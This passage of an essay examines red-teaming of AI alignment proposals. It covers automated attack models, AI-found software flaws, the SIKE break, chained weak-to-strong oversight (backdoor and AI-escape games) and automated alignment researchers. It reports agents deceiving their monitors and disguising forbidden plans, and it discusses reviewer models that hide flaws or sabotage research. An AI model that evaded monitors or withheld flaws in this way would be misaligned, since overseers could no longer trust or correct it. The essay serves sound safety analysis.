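Most of what GPT-Red did looks like a larger and better-trained search over familiar kinds of attack. OpenAI says an early version discovered a new class of attack, with success rates above 95% on GPT-5.1. But people could evidently find this class too, since outside researchers did so independently at about the same time, and a strategy of the same name had the highest success rate of the 27 that Dziemian and colleagues identified in the human contest.

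OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The new model then resisted every human-written attack in the contest's dataset, except one that the grader had wrongly counted as a success, and GPT-Red's success rate in those scenarios fell below 4%. These results are good evidence that GPT-5.6 resists known attacks, but weaker evidence that it would resist a new attacker, because the human-written attacks were designed for older models and GPT-5.6 had been trained on GPT-Red's.

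### Old flaws in heavily tested software

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes flaws that an Anthropic model found in widely used programs. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another had made the video library FFmpeg vulnerable for 16 years. Testers had run FFmpeg on millions of randomly generated files to see if any crashed it, and Anthropic says automated tools had already covered the faulty line.

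The model made about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD for less than $20,000 and several hundred on FFmpeg for about $10,000. The OpenBSD runs also produced several dozen other findings. Each run generally started from a different file, which spread the search across the code. Nobody has a comparable figure for the earlier reviewers' effort, so a budget ratio can't be calculated. The flaws were subtle combinations of ordinary programming mistakes, which suggests that the model found them through a more thorough search rather than a new concept.

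Carlini and colleagues also compared models by running each one once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and grading the crashes on a five-step severity scale. Two earlier Claude models each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two mildest levels and one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two mildest levels, a little over twice as many, and took complete control of the program in ten cases, which neither earlier model ever did.

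The gap was even wider when the models had to exploit flaws they already knew about. Claude Opus 4.6 had found a set of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. This supports the idea that reviewers can find a flaw long before they can exploit it, and it means they shouldn't dismiss a flaw just because their own attempts to exploit it fail.

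Outsiders could check few of the other findings at first, because more than 99% were still unpatched and Anthropic was withholding the details. Security contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them, which is encouraging, although Anthropic was paying them. Anthropic's researchers also said that the FFmpeg flaw, one of their headline examples, was not critical and would be hard to exploit.

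The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, gave a more independent assessment. According to heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, Mythos reported five problems, and the maintainers, who had expected more, confirmed one low-severity vulnerability. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

Other AI tools had already examined curl thoroughly. *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026) says their reports had led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, including fixes for probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. In this case, a thorough review whose findings had been fixed was a fairly good guide to what a stronger searcher would find next.

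A tool's own count of flaws is less reliable. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers say they accepted five of another AI scanner's 45 reports as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. The results at curl may also not apply to software that has been examined less closely. Schneier says the main unknowns in the contest between attackers and defenders include how plentiful vulnerabilities are and how easy they are to find.

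### SIKE and a theorem from 1997

SIKE was an encryption scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for candidate schemes in 2016 and received 82 the next year, according to StatNano (2022). After three rounds of review, NIST announced in July 2022 that four would become standards and that four more, including SIKE, would go through another round.

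Within weeks, Castryck and Decru, two researchers at KU Leuven, had broken it. Their attack, described in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, took about an hour on a single processor core to recover the secret key for the version aimed at NIST's lowest security level. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, gives times of about 2, 8 and 20 hours for the stronger versions. The attack also took less than five minutes to solve a challenge for which Microsoft had offered $50,000.

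The attack takes an hour to run, but that doesn't indicate how long it took to discover. The researchers applied a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, according to a passage quoted in The Quantum Insider's *Post-Quantum Safe Algorithm Candidate Cracked in an Hour on a PC*. Their success did not depend on having more computing power than earlier reviewers. Anyone reviewing SIKE could have looked up the theorem, but nobody had used it to break the scheme before. David Jao, one of SIKE's inventors, called the attack "really unexpected" in an email quoted in Packet Storm's *Post Quantum Encryption Contender Is Taken Out By Single Core PC*.

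A team that didn't make this connection had almost no chance of finding the flaw, and might have found nothing in another year of the same work. A larger safety margin didn't help much either, since the versions with the highest security level lasted only 19 hours longer than the weakest one.

Reviewers who didn't know Kani's theorem might still have noticed the kind of flaw. The attack relies on extra information that the two parties exchange while agreeing on a key, and a reviewer could have asked whether that information revealed too much. Asking this wouldn't have been enough to show that the scheme was broken, but the reviewer would have known what sort of mathematician to consult.

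### What has survived

Stories about broken systems attract attention, so a list of them exaggerates how often long reviews fail. The four schemes that NIST had selected as standards use different mathematics from SIKE, and SoS-VO's *Post-quantum Encryption Contender Is Taken Out by Single-Core PC and 1 Hour* reports that the attack did not affect them. Feisty Duck's *The End of SIDH and SIKE* reports that some schemes more closely related to SIKE also survived, including CSIDH, another way of agreeing on a key, and several signature schemes. But it also notes that Rainbow, another promising candidate, had been broken only months earlier.

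Factoring large numbers is a longer-lived example. Encryption has relied on its difficulty since the 1970s, which gives people a strong reason to look for a faster method. Yet nobody has factored RSA-2048, and the record on ordinary computers is a number less than half as long. A large enough quantum computer would be a different kind of searcher, and NIST wanted new schemes because one might be built.

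Things that have survived review can also mislead. Until 2026, the flawed code in OpenBSD would have counted as a success for 27 years of review. A better way to correct for selection bias is to choose a group before anyone knows the outcomes, then count how many fail.

| Group chosen in advance | Later search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight schemes still in NIST's competition in July 2022 | Public research over the following weeks | One broken |
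| Contest scenarios with GPT-5.1 as the target | GPT-Red | 84% broken |
| About 7,000 entry points in open-source software | One run each by Mythos Preview | Crashes at about 9% |

The results differ enormously, partly because some searches were more thorough than others. One run at an entry point is a light test, whereas GPT-Red could repeatedly revise its attacks. Prior scrutiny also differed, since cryptographers had been trying to break the NIST schemes for years and few of the entry points are likely to have had that much attention. No single failure rate from this table would be a sensible estimate for an alignment proposal.

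### Applying these cases to a written proposal

In most of these cases, the later searcher looked for familiar kinds of flaw but spent more hours, made more attempts or worked more skilfully. This was true of the Constitutional Classifiers, GPT-Red and Mythos Preview cases. In all three, the searcher faced a huge number of possible inputs or lines of code and could quickly check whether an attack had worked. The same is true for parts of an alignment scheme, such as a trained model, a monitor or a grader's code. Reviewers of these parts should expect a stronger searcher to find flaws they missed, and the budget ratio is a reasonable way to think about how many.

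A written objective may have only a few flaws, and nobody can test a hypothetical failure by running it. A stronger reviewer might produce a dozen objections and leave people to argue about which are real. The curl maintainers, by contrast, needed only a few hours to sort Mythos's five reports, because they could check each one against the code and its documentation.

The capability study applies least well to reviewing a proposal. Its targets got better at recognising and refusing attacks as they became more capable, but a document has no such defence. The finding that more capable attackers did better against the same targets is still relevant, though the skill involved may be different. Attackers' success correlated more closely with their scores in social science than in science and mathematics, and Panfilov and colleagues suspect that psychological insight and persuasiveness helped.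 Finding a hole in an argument probably depends more on other abilities.

SIKE is the closest match to an alignment proposal. It was a short, public design that specialists had examined for years, and it had one deep flaw that took a new idea to find. An argument for the safety of a training scheme could fail in the same way, and might be more likely to, since alignment is a younger field than cryptography and its reviewers have had less time to try ideas from other fields. If so, a team that has found nothing for two years would often do better to bring in someone with different training than to continue for a third year.

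But the two searchers who broke SIKE were people, and they found a flaw that many specialists had missed by seeing how to apply a published theorem. No machine in these cases found a flaw that people could not understand once they saw it. That is only weak evidence against the strongest form of the superhuman-search argument, because models as strong as Mythos Preview and GPT-Red had existed for only a few months when these tests took place.

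## Reviewing with AI, one model generation at a time

Reviewers, too, can use models such as GPT-Red and Mythos Preview. They can also limit the question to whether a proposal would survive the next model, rather than every future model. Both changes reduce the budget ratio, because AI systems do most of the searching and the adversary is only one generation ahead of them.

### The cycle

Alignment researchers have proposed similar ladders since at least 2018. In recursive reward modelling, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it, models that predict human preferences give feedback to other models, and each more capable reward model helps to train a more powerful system. A version for reviewing proposals could go as follows:

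1. The strongest model that developers already trust attacks the proposal for the next one. People judge its objections, and the builder makes repairs.
2. Once a search of the agreed size finds nothing more, developers train the next model in a restricted environment.
3. The trusted model examines the new one, including its weights and training data, for failures that the written proposal didn't reveal.
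4. If the new model passes, it becomes the trusted reviewer for its successor.
5. It also searches everything that earlier reviewers approved and that people still use.

The last step matters even though a finished model doesn't become more capable by itself. Later models may depend on the same monitor or grader, and could exploit a flaw in it that the original reviewers missed.

Reviewing one generation at a time also answers part of the superhuman-search argument. Someone in the tenth century could not have anticipated the air conditioner, but an engineer working twenty years before its invention might have, because the physics was already known. Similarly, a model only slightly weaker than the one that would exploit a flaw may be able to find that flaw even when people can't.

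OpenAI has already done parts of this. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that a model for long-running tasks had failed in ways the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations didn't cover. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, and then restored limited access. In August, it held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models continuously trying to break out of its training environments. Those teams attack the containment, but not the argument that training will produce an aligned model.

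### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

The cycle works only if a model can reliably check a somewhat stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this in four games between a "Guard", which oversees, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat the oversight. They rated the players with Elo scores, a system from chess. If the Houdini's rating in a game is *D* points above the Guard's, the Guard wins with probability

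1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

They then related these ratings to each model's general strength, taken from a public site where people compare models' answers. They used the fitted trends to estimate how well a chain of oversight would work if each overseen model became the next Guard. The last column below gives their estimates for a chain with the best number of steps, where the final Houdini's general strength is 400 points above the first Guard's.

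| Game | Houdini | Guard | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | a secret player who eliminates the others | five villagers who try to identify that player | 13.5% |
| Debate | two debaters on opposite sides | a judge who picks the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | a programmer who hides a flaw in a program | an auditor who looks for it | 10.0% |
| Wargames | an AI that tries to escape, in a role-play | its monitor | 9.4% |

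The figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

Using more steps makes each gap smaller but adds chances to fail, because every step has to succeed. Suppose the Guard has an 800-point advantage in the game when both players are equally strong in general, and the final Houdini is 1,000 points stronger than the first Guard. If ratings in the game rise point for point with general strength, the chance of success is 24% with one step, 72% with two and 86% with six, and it falls if more steps are added. Without the 800-point advantage, one step succeeds 0.3% of the time and no number of steps does better. So adding steps helps only if overseeing is easier than escaping oversight for equally strong models. Reviewers can create some of that advantage by giving the overseer more hours and better access.

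Backdoor Code is the closest of the four games to a review. The auditors had the easier task to begin with, but the Houdinis improved faster as models became stronger. They produced working backdoors more often but got no better at hiding the ones that worked.

The percentages are poor forecasts for a real review. Engels and colleagues played only single steps and calculated the results for chains from straight-line fits. They also told the models to deceive, and used models such as GPT-4o that are far weaker than current ones. The backdoors were often obvious to people. The condition for when extra steps help depends less on these details, because it follows from multiplying the probabilities.

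### Automated researchers at Anthropic

More recent work tests whether AI systems can do alignment research at all. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner at Anthropic gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to fix in small open models. The failures included deception, reward hacking and *sycophancy* (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score on several benchmarks.

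The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on an idea. They proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because they could see their scores and try again while the researchers could not, and because their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150.

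In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit. The version Anthropic released after its full alignment training closed 72%. This resembles one turn of the cycle, in which a weaker model helps align its successor.

The study tests how well agents find remedies, not how well they attack proposals. Someone had already named each failure and built benchmarks for it, so the agents could always measure their progress. A reviewer of a new proposal has to find out what the failure is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents need a benchmark to improve against, and that some failures are too new or too rare to have one.

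Anthropic's 2025 auditing game is closer to a real review. Teams with limited time looked for an objective that Marks and colleagues had hidden in a model. Developers could run the same exercise with AI auditors to measure how often a proposed reviewer finds a serious flaw and how much access it needs.

### The cost of one generation

Suppose the next model finds flaws five times as fast as the reviewing model and searches for 100,000 agent-hours. The reviewer would need 500,000 agent-hours to match that search. To hold the worst-case risk from a single flaw to 1%, the reviewer would have to search about 36 times as long as that, or 18 million agent-hours. If it searched for only 100,000 agent-hours, the same as the next model, that risk would be 58%.

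At $4 an hour, 18 million hours would cost $72 million. The 30,000 agents that Anthropic reported running at once in August could do the work in 25 days. A large company could manage this, but 25 days is slow by the industry's standards. The blogger thezvi notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that less than a month separated GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI's decision to cancel the release of its successor. Reviewers who accepted a 5% risk would need about 3.4 million hours, at a cost of $14 million.

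The risk also adds up over generations. If each review leaves an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of disaster over ten generations is nearly 10%. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring this risk as a half-life, the time until the chance of having kept control falls to 50%. At 1% per generation the half-life is 69 generations, but at 5% it is fewer than 14.

These sums assume that the reviewing agents search independently and report what they find. There are reasons to doubt both.

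### Shared blind spots

A reviewing model and its successor may come from the same company, be trained on much of the same data and have the same gaps. Chen and colleagues found that their agents tended to settle on one approach to each failure, usually the one that dominated the published literature. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. If reviewing agents converge like this, they may spend most of their 18 million hours repeating the same searches.

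The most dangerous flaws are those that the reviewing model misses but the next model can see. If the next model can't see a flaw either, it won't exploit it on purpose, so some shared blind spots are harmless for a while. But a training run can still find the flaw by trial and error, and a person or another company's model might notice it.

Reviewers can push agents away from their usual ideas. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model judged sufficiently novel, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41. The novel methods did at least as well on the benchmarks, but on a separate audit one did much better and the other did worse. Reviewers could tolerate many bad ideas if one revealed a new kind of flaw, so requiring novelty may suit a review better than it suited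 this study.

Outside reviewers also help. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October 2026 after adding safeguards. According to CNA's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, METR and Redwood Research later that month reported several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system.

### Reviewers that withhold what they find

A misaligned reviewer might find a flaw and not report it, perhaps so that its successor will share its goals. Joe Carlsmith, in the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, lists this and deliberate sabotage of the research among the ways that automating alignment research could fail.

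More searching can't make up for the risk that a reviewer hides what it finds. If there is a 10% chance that the reviewer would hide a serious flaw, the likelihood ratio of its null result can never fall below 0.1. Someone who began at even odds would still put the chance of a flaw at 9% after an unlimited search that found nothing. The error can also spread to later generations, because a misaligned successor that the reviewer wrongly passes becomes the next reviewer.

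The agents in Chen and colleagues' study sometimes tried to mislead their overseers. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the model that approved its code. None of the eight reached the top three for the failure it targeted. The true rate could be higher, since the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the research, approved the code and confirmed suspected cheating.

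Developers can test a reviewer on planted flaws, but it might recognise these and report only them. Real flaws that people have found and kept secret would make a better test. A second reviewer also helps if it would hide different flaws. Two reviewers that each have an independent 10% chance of hiding the flaw reduce the lowest possible ratio to 0.01, but two versions of one model are unlikely to be independent. An older, weaker model may be worth including for this reason, if developers have better grounds to trust it.

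### Judging the objections

People still have to decide which objections are sound. If the agents raised one objection per 1,000 hours, they would raise 18,000 in 18 million hours. If each objection took two hours to read, ten specialists would need almost two years to read them all.

Other agents could merge duplicate objections and group them by kind of flaw, which would leave far fewer. But people may also be unable to tell whether an objection is right. Carlsmith separates alignment research that resembles ordinary experimental science from conceptual research, where people evaluate claims mostly by thinking about them. He considers this a comparatively weak method and notes that researchers already disagree about which existing alignment work is good. A failure story about a system nobody has built is usually conceptual.

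Carlsmith argues that people who could solve alignment by themselves might still fail to recognise a good argument from an AI, because researchers don't judge their colleagues' work on its content alone. They usually also have reason to believe that a colleague is trying to get the right answer, and they may lack that evidence about an AI. He therefore distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it, and expects reviewers to need both.

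His plan is to automate experimental research first, then use it to improve the evaluation of everything else. A red team following this plan would turn objections into experiments where possible. If an agent claims that an objective rewards tampering with a monitor, developers can train a small model on that objective and see whether it tampers. Agents could run thousands of such tests, and people would only have to judge whether the small model is a fair stand-in. Objections that no experiment can settle would still need human judgement.

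Carlsmith thinks there is a real chance of automating alignment research safely. He argues that the research doesn't require a superintelligence, because AI systems as good as the best human experts would already speed it up enormously. The early model generations are therefore the easiest to check, and people should use them to improve their methods before the reviewing models surpass humans.

### When one step is too large

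The chain of reviews may fail if a new model is much stronger than its reviewer. In the agent-hours example, a successor that found flaws 50 times as fast, rather than five times, would raise the required effort from 18 million agent-hours to 180 million. If the successor also understood things that the reviewer couldn't, no number of hours would be enough.

Reviewing in smaller steps takes fewer hours. Developers could first review a model about seven times as fast as the reviewer, then use that model to review a successor seven times as fast again. The two reviews would take about 51 million hours in total, and each would carry a 1% risk. Halving both risks, to keep the combined risk near 1%, would raise the time to about 103 million hours, still well below the 180 million for a single step. But this works only if the intermediate model passes its own review.

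Developers may not know how much more capable a new model is until they have trained it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each set capability limit. OpenAI would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. For a review, measuring how quickly the new model finds planted flaws would be more useful. Developers could do this at several points during training and stop for a review when the rate had risen by an agreed factor.

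### What a verdict should state

A verdict that holds only against the next model can mislead people who read it later, so reviewers should state the claim they attacked, the adversary they tried to match, the effort they spent and the conditions under which the verdict no longer holds.

Companies are starting to write documents that could hold this information. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases for training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI calling such cases "an aspirational north star" and says the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. The guidelines include attacking the training environment with models taken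 from frontier runs. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, they also say that several senior leaders should review each case and that any of them should be able to veto the run.

Neither these accounts nor thezvi's longer outline of the guidelines mentions a minimum search effort or an expiry date. thezvi doubts that following the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and wants OpenAI to count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stops it.

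OpenAI's later policies come closer to making a review's verdict expire. In November the company wrote that it requires a safety review before a model moves to each new stage. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will also check at least every six months whether the reports it prepares under EU rules need updating. The table compares an invented verdict with the closest requirement.

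| Part | Example of a verdict | Nearest requirement at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Training on this objective will not reward tampering with the monitor | A structured argument about the risks of a training run |
| Adversary | The next model, up to five times as fast as the reviewer, for 100,000 agent-hours | Attacks on containment by the company's strongest models |
| Effort | 18 million agent-hours with access to weights and training data; the reviewer found 46 of 50 planted flaws | None reported |
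| Expiry | When the objective, grader or data changes, when a faster model appears, or after six months | A review before each stage; six-monthly reassessment of EU reports |

The EU reports are an imperfect model for when a verdict should expire. OpenAI must revise them if the reviewed model's own capabilities change or new integrations increase the risk, but a verdict can also go out of date because a stronger searcher appears elsewhere. The processes in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also apply mainly to models OpenAI has deployed externally, so they would not reopen the review of a training proposal.

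Some safety arguments make clear when they stop applying. When AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, began sketching safety cases, it reasoned that existing models lacked the capabilities needed for an irreversible loss of human control, so testing for those capabilities was enough. That argument stops applying as soon as a model shows those capabilities in the tests. A red team's null result doesn't indicate when it expires, so reviewers have to include the date and the triggering events in their verdict.
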